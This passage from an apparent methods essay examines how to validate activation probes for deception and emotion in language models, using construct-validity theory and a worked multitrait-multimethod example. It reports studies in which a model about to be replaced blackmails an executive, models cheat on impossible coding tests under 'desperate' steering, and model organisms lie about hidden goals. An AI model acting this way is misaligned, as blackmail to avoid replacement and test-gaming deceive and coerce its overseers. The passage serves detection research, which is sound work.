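The partial correlation may still overstate what the probe adds, because a noisy text classifier misses some of the information in the text, and that information is then attributed to the probe. Correcting the classifier's two correlations for attenuation lowers the partial correlation to 0.13 if the classifier's reliability is 0.80, and to zero if it is 0.72. Researchers should therefore make the text classifier as good as they can.

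A partial correlation near 0 doesn't always count against the label. An angry reply usually contains angry words. If the text fully expresses the construct, a perfect probe and a perfect text classifier will give the same scores, so neither can add anything to the other. The null result then means that scoring these replies doesn't require a probe, and that they can't be used to distinguish the construct from its expression in words. It is evidence against the label only if the construct should sometimes be present without showing in the text, as when a lie reads exactly like the truth.

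Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, created such a case. They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript shows that the model knows better, for instance because a tool has just reported the opposite, and introspective if recognizing it requires knowledge about the model itself. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labeled for contextual falsehoods, then tested them on two model organisms that both deny having a particular hidden goal. One has the goal and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure. A small transformer probe that reads many tokens at several layers still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

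The two sets of activations came from different models, so a constant difference between the models' scores could have produced the same result. Another of their tests is less open to this objection because it compares a model's true hidden goal with other goals. The AUROC in that test reached 0.997.

### Emotion directions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared directions with behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 stories about each emotion on each of 100 topics. The prompt told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also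 removed the main components of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce confounds.

The labels came from the instructions to the story writer, so they did not contaminate the later behavioral tests. Before running those tests, the researchers checked the directions in other settings. In ordinary documents, each direction's highest readings fell on passages that depicted the matching emotion. The directions also responded to messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one about a daughter's first steps.

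In another test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers. Only one digit differed and the user sounded happy in both versions, so a count of emotional words can't explain the result.

The researchers then had the model choose between pairs of activities, drawn from a set of 64, and converted its choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The Elo score correlated 0.71 with the reading for "blissful" and −0.74 with the reading for "hostile". With 64 activities, the best of 171 irrelevant directions would typically give a correlation of only about 0.4, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The wording of the activities is a more serious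 alternative explanation, because anyone could guess most of the ranking from how pleasant they sound.

Steering addresses this rival explanation because it leaves the words unchanged. Steering toward "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering toward "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 directions, the steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction's original correlation with preference.

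The researchers also steered the model in situations where it might misbehave. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering toward "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 0%. Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative.

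In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated in about 5% of runs with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% with strong steering toward it. In one steered run that ended in cheating, the text showed no sign of desperation, so a text classifier would have missed the cause. However, the researchers had introduced the desperation by steering, so this example doesn't show how often the direction causes cheating unnoticed in ordinary use.

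Sofroniew and colleagues report that their emotion directions follow whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. They also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion from 15 options. Its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents its highest readings were on passages with little emotional content, so they did not accept it as a measure of a lasting state.

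The term "functional emotions" means that a model's representations of emotion concepts produce behavior resembling that of a person with the emotion. It does not imply that the model feels anything. A high probe reading for "desperate" therefore supports the claim that the concept of desperation is active, which is weaker than the claim that the model is desperate.

### What reproductions confirmed

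Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same number of emotions, topics and stories. The correct direction had the highest reading in 9 of the 12 scenarios that implied an emotion, and 139 of the 171 directions had a correlation with preference above 0.3 in absolute value. The correlations with preference were close to those in the original study, but the steering results were not.

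| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Sofroniew and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B (Hong) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion and preference | 0.71 ("blissful") | 0.70 ("content") |
| "Hostile" and preference | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Elo change, steering toward the positive emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Elo change, steering toward "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between steering effect and original correlation, 35 directions | 0.85 | −0.96 |

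Only 3 of the 35 directions moved preferences the expected way. Hong regards the size of the last correlation as evidence of a robust causal effect, but its sign was the opposite of what the network predicted. Hong's explanation is that positive steering strengthened Llama's rejection of unsafe and unpleasant activities more than its preference for the others, which lowered the average. This is plausible, but Hong proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a test on new activities.

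Differences in method may also have contributed. Hong steered at one layer, while the original study steered at several, and Hong had to guess some settings that the original did not report. By Hong's figures, the shift for "content" was less than 1% of the range of Llama's scores, and the shift for "blissful" was about 8% of the range of Claude's.

Other replications examined how the emotion directions relate to one another. In Claude, the main axis of variation among them correlated 0.81 with human ratings of valence. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found a correlation of 0.72 in Gemma 2 27B, and van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peaks of 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. The second axis, for the intensity of an emotion, matched human ratings less reliably. Van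 der Ben and colleagues found that its correlation reached 0.45 when one model wrote the stories but never exceeded 0.21 when the other did.

Hollowell also found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them. Much of the agreement with human ratings may therefore come from the meanings of individual words. Neither study tested behavior, so they are evidence that models represent emotion concepts in similar ways, but not that these concepts affect behavior in similar ways.

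### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Most contrast sets for deception rely on instructions, so it matters whether instructed deception resembles spontaneous deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, which a user then asked about. In the instructed setting, the prompt told the model to be honest, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous setting, it only gave the model a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged which replies were deceptive.

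The mean-difference directions for spontaneous and instructed deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while those trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception.

The score of 0.918 is more useful for validation because the instructed probes were trained on the instructions, not the judge's labels. Probes trained and tested on spontaneous replies scored higher, at 0.981, but the same judge labeled both their training and test data. The 0.918 score is still slightly inflated because it comes from the best combination of token positions. It also can't show that a probe provides information beyond the text, since the judge reached its verdicts by reading the text.

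A classifier trained to tell instructed fabrication, omission and honesty apart was poor at identifying the type of deception in spontaneous replies. It recognized 99.5% of the honest replies, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. On this evidence, calling a probe built from instructed lies a "deception" probe might be justified in spontaneous cases, but calling it a "fabrication" probe would not be.

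The instructed directions generally worked better for steering than the spontaneous ones. On prompts that only gave a reason to deceive, the instructed direction raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the activations. The instructed direction may also have much the same effect as the instruction it came from, in which case its strength is little evidence of how the model deceives without being instructed to.

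### Models with verified beliefs

A model organism trained to say false things may be doing so by reflex rather than lying. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms. For most families, they found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They therefore trained 13 of their own from two Qwen models. One kind treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested for the belief in tasks unlike the training data. Translating "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, requires choosing a masculine or feminine participle. On average, the organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks when trained from the older Qwen model and 78%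 when trained from the newer one.

The table compares detection of lies requested by a prompt with detection of the organisms' lies. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
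| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still usually scored lies higher than honest replies. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations.

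The probes also failed for different reasons. When the researchers used a prompt instead of training to produce the gender secret, the instruction-pair probe still did poorly, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe is the one whose ranking a character prompt had reversed in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its worse performance on the trained version is more likely due to the training.

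A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this score is partly an artifact, because they had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which is another case of criterion contamination. They also describe a deeper circularity, since proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified test set therefore consists of lies that some method could already detect.

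Hollinsworth and colleagues have since reported that their probes are highly effective in the same setting. Their training data were far more varied, and their probes had access to more of the activations. The earlier failures were therefore evidence against particular probes, not against the idea that these models represent their own lies.

### When the probe and the behavior disagree

Suppose a probe flags a reply as dishonest but a judge considers it honest. Cronbach and Meehl note that when two measures of one construct correlate less than expected, researchers can't tell from the correlation whether the problem is in the first measure, the second, or the formulation of the construct. Always siding with the judge would treat its verdicts as a perfect criterion, and no one has such a criterion.

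When the probe and the judge disagree, a third measure can help if its labels weren't used to build either of them. For lies, the researcher could ask the same question again without the incentive to lie. Suppose the researcher does this for 100 replies that the judge labels honest but the probe flags as lies, and for 100 that both label honest. If the answer changes in 40 of the first group and 5 of the second, the probe is detecting lies that the judge misses. If it changes in 5 of each group, most of the flags are probably false alarms. If the disputed replies are mostly from characters like the medieval peasant, the disagreement is about the definition of lying.

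### Correcting the first criterion

As with the thermometer, psychologists came to trust Binet's intelligence scale over the criterion that first justified it. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the scale gained acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgments. Without this agreement, psychologists would have discarded it, as they had discarded reaction time. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for whatever had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's schoolwork.

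The stages in the thermometer's history suggest four conditions for a probe.

1. The probe agrees roughly with the first criterion, as mercury rose when things felt hotter. Many lie probes already agree with instruction labels or with a judge.
2. Different researchers who build the probe get much the same scores. Noël's results for evaluation awareness suggest that this is often untrue, because new wording usually gave a substantially different direction. By comparison, Luikham's judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of verdicts about fabrication.
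3. Relations with other things become more regular when the probe replaces the criterion, as melting points did with the thermometer. The share of lies might rise more steadily with the size of an incentive when the probe counts them than when a judge does. In disputed cases, a third measure should usually side with the probe.
4. A theory explains why the probe works, as the kinetic theory did for mercury. For lying, it would have to describe how a model represents the truth, produces a statement that conflicts with it, and leaves a trace of the conflict in the activations that the probe reads.

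Nobody has a theory of this kind for lying. If a probe met the first three conditions, researchers could still accept its result over a judge's on the kinds of reply they had tested it on. They would have little reason to do so on unfamiliar kinds, because they could not tell whether whatever made the probe work was still present.

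## Deciding whether the measures share one construct

A third measure can help settle a disputed reply, but a researcher with a probe, a judge and a behavioral test also needs to know whether all three reflect one construct across hundreds of replies. The main evidence is the correlations among them, but some of these will be high for reasons unrelated to deception. Two probes can agree because both respond to unusual text, and two ratings from one judge can agree because the judge is biased against curt replies.

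### Crossing traits with methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait, which the test should measure, and a method, which produces the score. Two scores can correlate because they share a trait or because they share a method, so Campbell and Fiske recommend measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods. The table of all the resulting correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

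Campbell and Fiske (1959) reprint data from 1934 that show why one method is not enough. Schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but the ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with the association test for courtesy. Someone who had seen only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are nearly always honest. It is more likely that the children gave classmates they liked high ratings on every trait.

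Probes can produce the same illusion, as Natarajan and colleagues' correlated control probes for joking, hallucinating and protecting privacy suggest.

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading the matrix:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method.
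3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods measure them.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the other three concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests often failed the second, although it looks too obvious to need stating. They thought that failing the third was probably typical in research on differences between people.

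### An invented matrix

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a deception probe measures deception or the violation of instructions, a rival that misled most of the earlier lie probes. The researcher measures both traits in the same 500 replies, using three methods:

- **Probe.** One probe reads deception from the activations and another reads instruction violation.
- **Judge.** A language model reads the transcript and rates each trait.
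- **Rerun.** The researcher asks the question again with one change and records how far the answer moves. For deception, the change removes the incentive to lie. For violation, it repeats the instruction more prominently.

Neither the judge nor the rerun supplied labels for the probes. Suppose also that every score is built in the same way:

score = 0.6 × trait + 0.7 × method + noise

The method term is whatever a method adds to both of its scores, such as the judge's bias against curt replies. Each trait, method term and score has a variance of 1. The trait accounts for 0.6², or 36%, of a score's variance, the method term for 49%, and noise for the other 15%. The two traits, deception and violation, correlate at 0.5, and the method terms are independent of one another and of the traits.

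The correlation between two scores is the sum of what they have in common:

- same trait, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- different traits, same method: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.18 + 0.49 = 0.67
- different traits, different methods: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

In the full matrix, D stands for deception and V for violation. The diagonal holds the reliabilities, and the correlations for the same trait measured by different methods are in bold.

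| | Probe D | Probe V | Judge D | Judge V | Rerun D | Rerun V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe D | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Probe V | 0.67 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Judge D | **0.36** | 0.18 | (0.85) | | | |
| Judge V | 0.18 | **0.36** | 0.67 | (0.85) | | |
| Rerun D | **0.36** | 0.18 | **0.36** | 0.18 | (0.85) | |
| Rerun V | 0.18 | **0.36** | 0.18 | **0.36** | 0.67 | (0.85) |

The matrix meets the first two criteria. With 500 replies, each of the smaller correlations has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.36 is clearly above both zero and 0.18. The matrix fails the third criterion because 0.36 is well below 0.67. The fourth criterion requires at least three traits, since two traits have only one correlation between them and no pattern to compare.

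Failing the third criterion doesn't mean that deception and violation are the same thing. Dividing 0.18 by 0.36 gives 0.5, which is the true correlation between the traits. The division works because both numbers contain the factor 0.6 × 0.6, which cancels, and neither contains any method variance. If the scores depend on their traits to different degrees, the same idea gives, for methods 1 and 2:

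trait correlation = √[ r(D₁, V₂) × r(D₂, V₁) / ( r(D₁, D₂) × r(V₁, V₂) ) ]

The failure does show that one deception score is a poor measure of deception, because more of its variance comes from the method than from the trait. Averaging the three deception scores keeps the trait variance at 0.36 but cuts the method and noise variances to a third, so deception accounts for 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.163 + 0.05), or 63%, of the average's variance.

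### When methods overlap or the trait is wrong

The division works only if the methods are independent. If the three method terms correlate at 0.4, every correlation between different methods rises by 0.49 × 0.4, or about 0.20. The same-trait correlations become 0.56, and the correlations that share neither trait nor method become 0.38. Their ratio is 0.68, which overstates how strongly deception and violation are correlated. But the difference between the two sets of correlations is still 0.18. Campbell and Fiske think such a difference may be the most anyone can hope for in practice, and they call it evidence of relative validity, meaning variance specific to a trait beyond what the methods share.

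The loadings of real scores are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a statistical model that has one factor for each trait and one for each method. The invented study is too small for the full version of this model. Researchers would have to estimate 16 unknowns from 15 correlations, because the model has six trait loadings, six method loadings, one correlation between traits and three between methods. With a third trait, there would be 24 unknowns and 36 correlations.

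Even then, the estimation may fail. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating the full model often yields no solution or impossible negative variances, even on simulated data built to fit it. Simpler versions run more reliably because they restrict the method factors, for instance by assuming that methods don't correlate, but experts disagree about which version to use. Marsh and colleagues prefer to measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimate the correlations corrected for measurement error, and apply the original criteria to them. For a probe, the indicators could be versions built from different pairs of prompts.

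No version of the model can establish whether the trait factor is deception or something that accompanies it. If every deceptive reply in the test set also involves role-play, role-play raises all three deception scores and becomes part of the trait factor. Each serious rival concept therefore needs its own rows in the matrix, as violation has here. It also needs test cases that separate it from deception, since no matrix can distinguish two labels that always coincide. The rivals should also be closely related to deception. Campbell and Fiske remark that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests, but that a test of it should also be distinct from leadership. Similarly, a deception probe that is unaffected by the length of a reply has passed a much easier test than one that is unaffected by disobedience.

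Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on the investigator's purpose. Campbell and Fiske rearranged the results of a test of social intelligence whose parts covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary. The three parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, no higher than with different parts of an ordinary intelligence test, so the results didn't support social intelligence as a separate trait. When Campbell and Fiske regrouped the same correlations by type of task, comprehension and vocabulary showed some validity, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.47 between the social and ordinary versions. Similarly, the method factor that two probes share could be something real in the model, such as a response to improbable text, which another researcher might want to measure.

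### Where steering results belong

Steering effects don't belong in this matrix, because it correlates measures across replies. Each reply has a probe score, a judge's rating and a rerun result, but a steering effect compares two runs, so it describes the direction more than any one reply. A researcher could compute a steering effect for each question, but that would measure how easily the answer changes. If the model already lies in answer to a question, steering can't make it lie more, so the most deceptive cases might show the smallest effects.

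It is better to treat steering as an experiment and the other scores as its outcomes. In the invented example, raising deception by one standard deviation should raise the judge's and the rerun's deception scores by 0.6 each. Their violation scores should stay the same if deception doesn't cause violation, and should rise by 0.3 if deception's effect on violation explains the whole correlation between them. If the violation scores rise more than the deception scores, the direction is probably mislabeled.

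A researcher who steers at a layer can't use the probe's score at that layer as an outcome, because adding αv to the activation h changes the score w · h by α(w · v), whatever the model then does.

Cronbach and Meehl counted experiments on test-takers as evidence about validity. They cite Gulliksen's point that a test whose scores rise with coaching is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves pupils' intellectual work in school, but a poor one if it improves only their test-taking. A probe whose score rises under steering while the judge's ratings and the reruns stay the same resembles the poor measure. Cronbach and Meehl also discuss brain surgery, a drastic intervention that resembles removal. Porteus found that patients did worse on a maze test after brain operations but not on conventional verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of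 planfulness.

Inferring a cause from an intervention takes further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list several for each method, including that changing the activations doesn't switch on an otherwise dormant pathway and that the measured behavior reflects the concept. None of the ten papers on model internals that they examined had a section stating such assumptions, and five offered a measured effect as evidence of causation without saying why it would count as such. They chose the papers deliberately, so these figures don't show how common the omission is. A validation study should still follow their recommendation by listing the assumptions behind its steering result and testing at least one of them.

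### What independence is worth

Suppose a researcher considers two explanations of a probe's scores, deception and one rival, equally likely. The probe then passes three tests. Each pass has a probability of 0.9 if the probe measures deception and 0.3 if it measures the rival, so each pass is three times as likely if the probe measures deception.

If the tests are independent, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, and the probability of deception is 27/28, or 0.96. If the second and third tests always repeat the result of the first, the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the probability at 0.75. If there is an even chance that the three tests are copies of one another, the probability is 0.83, which is closer to the 0.75 for one test than to the 0.96 for three independent tests.

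Independence here means that, if the rival explanation were true, passing one test would not make the probe more likely to pass the next. Two tests can use different data and still fail this condition. For example, a probe that responds to role-play may pass tests on bluffing games and invented characters because both involve role-play.

Campbell and Fiske give an example of the same problem in human ratings. Staff members and teammates rated 124 clinical psychologists on a set of traits, and the psychologists rated themselves on the same traits. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings correlated at only 0.46. But the staff had access to the teammates' ratings when making their own, and both groups were rating other people. The lower correlation is better evidence that the ratings measured assertiveness, because its sources were more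 independent.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. Two probes from the same contrast set are near the reliability end. A probe and a sparse-autoencoder feature are further along, but both read the same activations. A probe and a rerun are further still, provided the rerun wasn't used to train the probe or choose its threshold. They consider agreement between two clearly distinct methods a satisfactory minimum, so one good behavioral test may be worth more than ten additional probes.

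The figure of 0.96 also holds only if deception has a single rival. Suppose a second rival would pass each test as often as deception would, and the researcher starts by giving all three explanations the same probability. After three independent passes, deception and the second rival each have a probability of 0.49. Further tests of the same kinds would eliminate the first rival but never separate deception from the second. Cronbach and Meehl give more weight to varied predictions because an equally good alternative is unlikely to fit all of them.

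### How much of the score is the construct

A probe can measure deception even if its scores also depend heavily on something else. Cronbach and Meehl think researchers should state the degree of validity as definitely as possible, instead of concluding that a test "is valid". Since no perfect measure of the construct exists, they suggest putting bounds on the proportion of variance in test scores that the construct explains.

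Their example is a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, so creativity accounts for at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a practical problem that requires some creativity, the tentative lower bound on creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%.

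Suppose creativity correlates a with the practical problem and c with the test. If the problem and the test share only creativity, their correlation of 0.60 equals a × c. Since a can't exceed 1, c must be at least 0.60, so creativity accounts for at least 36% (c²) of the test's variance. But if they also share something irrelevant, such as speed, and it contributes 0.20 of the correlation, only 0.40 is left for creativity and the lower bound falls to 16%. Cronbach and Meehl call their estimate tentative because of such overlap.

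The same calculation applies to a deception probe, and the upper bound is easier to justify. A researcher can make deception and a rival unrelated by building a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations, whereas psychologists can only define creativity as independent of knowledge. If the score correlates 0.40 with the likelihood of the text in such a set, likelihood accounts for 16% of the score's variance. If the score also correlates 0.30 with a second rival that is unrelated to both likelihood and deception, that rival accounts for another 9%, leaving at most 75% for deception. Noise in any of these measures shrinks the correlations, so they need the usual correction for attenuation.

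The bounds can be very wide. In the invented matrix, deception accounts for 36% of the probe's score, but the probe's correlation of 0.36 with the judge gives a lower bound of only 13%. The bound is low because the judge's rating is only partly about deception. A better outside measure would raise the bound without any change to the probe.

### Three accounts of validity

Researchers who agree about all of these numbers may still disagree about whether a probe is valid, because they mean different things by "valid". Suppose a lie probe satisfies every row of its nomological network, but all the test questions concerned facts that appeared many times in the model's training data. Every lie therefore also contradicted text that was common in that data, and the probe responds to that contradiction. It would miss a lie about a hidden goal that the model acquired in training but that the training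 data never mentioned, and nobody has yet tested it on such a lie.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) implies that the probe is valid only if lying exists as an attribute of the model and variations in lying cause variations in the scores. Whether these conditions hold doesn't depend on what anyone has discovered. If lying about a hidden goal doesn't raise the score, the probe was never a valid measure of such lies, however well it fitted its nomological network.

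They want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores, not how the attribute relates to other attributes. Probes suit this approach better than questionnaires do because the last step, from activation to score, is a known formula, so researchers only have to explain how lying changes the activation.

The causal account is less clear about lies on familiar facts. These lies make the model contradict familiar text, which raises the score, so lying does cause the variation. A valid measure can work indirectly, as a thermometer does when heat moves its reading by expanding the mercury. But heat always expands the mercury, whereas lying only sometimes contradicts familiar text. The two conditions therefore have to hold across all the cases the label covers. Someone could defend the probe as a valid measure of lies about familiar facts, but not of lies in general.

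Research on model internals might resolve Freiesleben's doubt about what it would mean for a model to possess such an attribute, if it found the mechanisms involved. Freiesleben thinks it has mostly found narrow ones, such as those for a landmark or for addition. The emotion directions in Claude are a partial counterexample, since steering along them changed the model's behavior. However, they are evidence about the model's emotion concepts, not about any emotions of its own.

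Messick and Kane would instead ask which claims about the scores the evidence supports. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) recommends setting out every inference and assumption between the scores and a proposed interpretation or use, then judging whether each is plausible. For the imagined probe, the argument might have three steps. The first is that lies scored higher than truths on the test questions, which is well supported. The second is that the same will hold for new questions about familiar facts, which is plausible. The third is that it will also hold for lies about hidden goals, for which there is no evidence. A user who wants to monitor hidden goals can see that the third step is unsupported without first deciding whether the model has an attribute called deception.

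Kane also separates interpretations from uses. An interpretation can be valid even if a use that rests on it is not. For example, a probe's scores might be a sound measure of lying, but using them as a training penalty could still be a bad idea if the model learned to lie without raising them.

The main objection to this approach comes from *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer, Kievit and colleagues, 2009). If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then measures of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released, "were valid" until the theory was refuted. By the same reasoning, the imagined probe is a valid measure of lying until someone tests it on hidden goals, and then it becomes invalid even though its weights haven't changed. A defender can reply that only the justification changes, because chemists had good reasons to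 interpret their measurements as they did and those reasons later failed. The reply is fair, but it gives up the ordinary meaning of "valid", and "supported so far" would describe the probe more accurately.

Freiesleben also objects that arguments about inferences offer little help in defining the construct. The imagined case supports this because a researcher would think of testing lies about hidden goals only if the definition of lying already covered them. According to Freiesleben, Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

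The network account, which Freiesleben defends, seems to do worst here because the imagined probe fits the network perfectly. If lying is whatever has the relations in the network, nothing yet distinguishes lying from contradicting familiar text. In a passage Freiesleben quotes, Borsboom and colleagues argue that hardly any psychological term can be singled out by its relations, because too many attributes fit the same description.

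Freiesleben replies that the problem may be sparse networks rather than the idea of a network. Psychologists would struggle to give the same people hundreds of tests, but researchers can easily give them to a model. More tests would solve the problem for the imagined probe if they included lies about hidden goals or about what a tool has just reported. Ten thousand more encyclopedia questions would enlarge the network without removing the confound.

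Freiesleben also argues that fit is at least necessary. If an attribute causes several scores, those scores should usually correlate, so a failure to fit counts against the causal claim too. This is generally right, but Cronbach and Meehl note an exception. Suppose one probe's score contains 0.6 × lying + 0.5 × disobedience and another's contains 0.6 × lying − 0.5 × disobedience, with lying and disobedience unrelated. The scores correlate at only 0.36 − 0.25, or 0.11, although lying affects both equally. Holding disobedience fixed raises the correlation to 0.36/0.75, or 0.48. Before counting a low correlation against the construct, a researcher should therefore check whether a known rival raises one score and lowers the other.

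Some theorists regard the three accounts as complementary, and for someone validating a probe they mostly are. The nomological network supplies the tests, and the causal account makes clear that those tests are evidence that lying itself changes the score. Listing the inferences keeps people from applying the label to cases that nobody has tested. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* similarly suggests treating theory evaluation and test validation as separate tasks. The accounts disagree about whether a probe with an undiscovered confound is valid. The causal use of "valid" is safer in that case, because a company that relies on the probe will miss the same lies however good its evidence was.

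### Reaching a verdict

When different methods fail to agree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Both methods may be inadequate, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The first step is to rule out noise by checking the reliabilities. The rest of the matrix may then show which explanation is right. If the deception probe agrees better with the judge's ratings of violation than with its ratings of deception, the probe probably measures violation. If each method works well for other traits but they disagree about deception, deception is more likely to be several things.

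The maze study's results support giving its valence direction a narrower name. It is still unclear whether the 16 types of deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues compared measure one construct, because the comparison used only one method and one writer and so fills only one block of the matrix.

The table below uses deception and violation as its example. "Clearly higher" should mean higher by at least an amount the researcher set before collecting the data, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero.

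| Pattern of evidence | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Deception scores from independent methods correlate clearly higher than scores that share neither trait nor method, including on kinds of text that no measure was built from. Steering raises the other methods' deception scores more than their violation scores. | One construct | Test a new rival that someone else proposes |
| The same correlations hold, but steering and removal have no effect at any layer | One construct that the model represents; undecided whether the model uses it | Check the interventions on a concept known to respond to them |
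| The methods agree on some kinds of case and not on others, and the boundary is easy to state, such as lies about familiar facts | A narrower construct | Put the boundary in the name and test it on new cases |
| The measures form groups that agree across methods within each group but not between groups. The groups reappear with new prompts and writers, and steering one leaves the others' behavior unchanged. | Several constructs | Name and validate each one separately |
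| Measures agree only when they share a method | Undecided | Add a clearly different method |
| The estimated correlation between deception and violation is close to 1 | Undecided between one broader construct and a confounded test set | Collect replies in which the two differ |
| Reliabilities are low, or the intervals include both agreement and disagreement | Undecided | Average over more versions of each measure, then repeat the comparison |

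## When the concept is only what the probe reads

Many validation studies will be inconclusive, and the researcher will still need a name for the score in the meantime. The cautious choice is an operational label, which describes only the procedure that produced the score. This idea is older than construct validity, and Cronbach and Meehl wrote partly to oppose it.

### Defining a concept by its procedure

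The physicist Percy Bridgman set out operationalism in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), the view that a concept means nothing more than the operations people carry out to apply it. Length, for example, is what someone gets by laying a measuring rod end to end. Astronomers can't lay rods to a star, so they work from the angles of light rays. By Bridgman's standard, distance measured this way is a different concept and strictly needs its own name. Relativity impressed Bridgman because Einstein had asked how anyone would check whether two distant events happen at the same time, when physicists had taken for granted that they either do or don't.

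Psychologists soon adopted the idea, but it suits probes even better than it suits psychological tests. The definition is public, since anyone with the model and the probe's weights can compute the score. It is exact, because the same activation always gets the same score. It also implies nothing beyond the score. Someone who reports that a response scored 5 on the instruction-pair probe hasn't claimed that the model intended anything, so they don't have to show that it did.

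But an operational definition can either settle what a word means or give researchers a provisional procedure for starting to investigate something they don't yet understand. The philosopher Uljana Feest argued in 2005 that psychologists of the 1930s such as S. S. Stevens and Edward Tolman mostly intended the second, and expected to revise their definitions.

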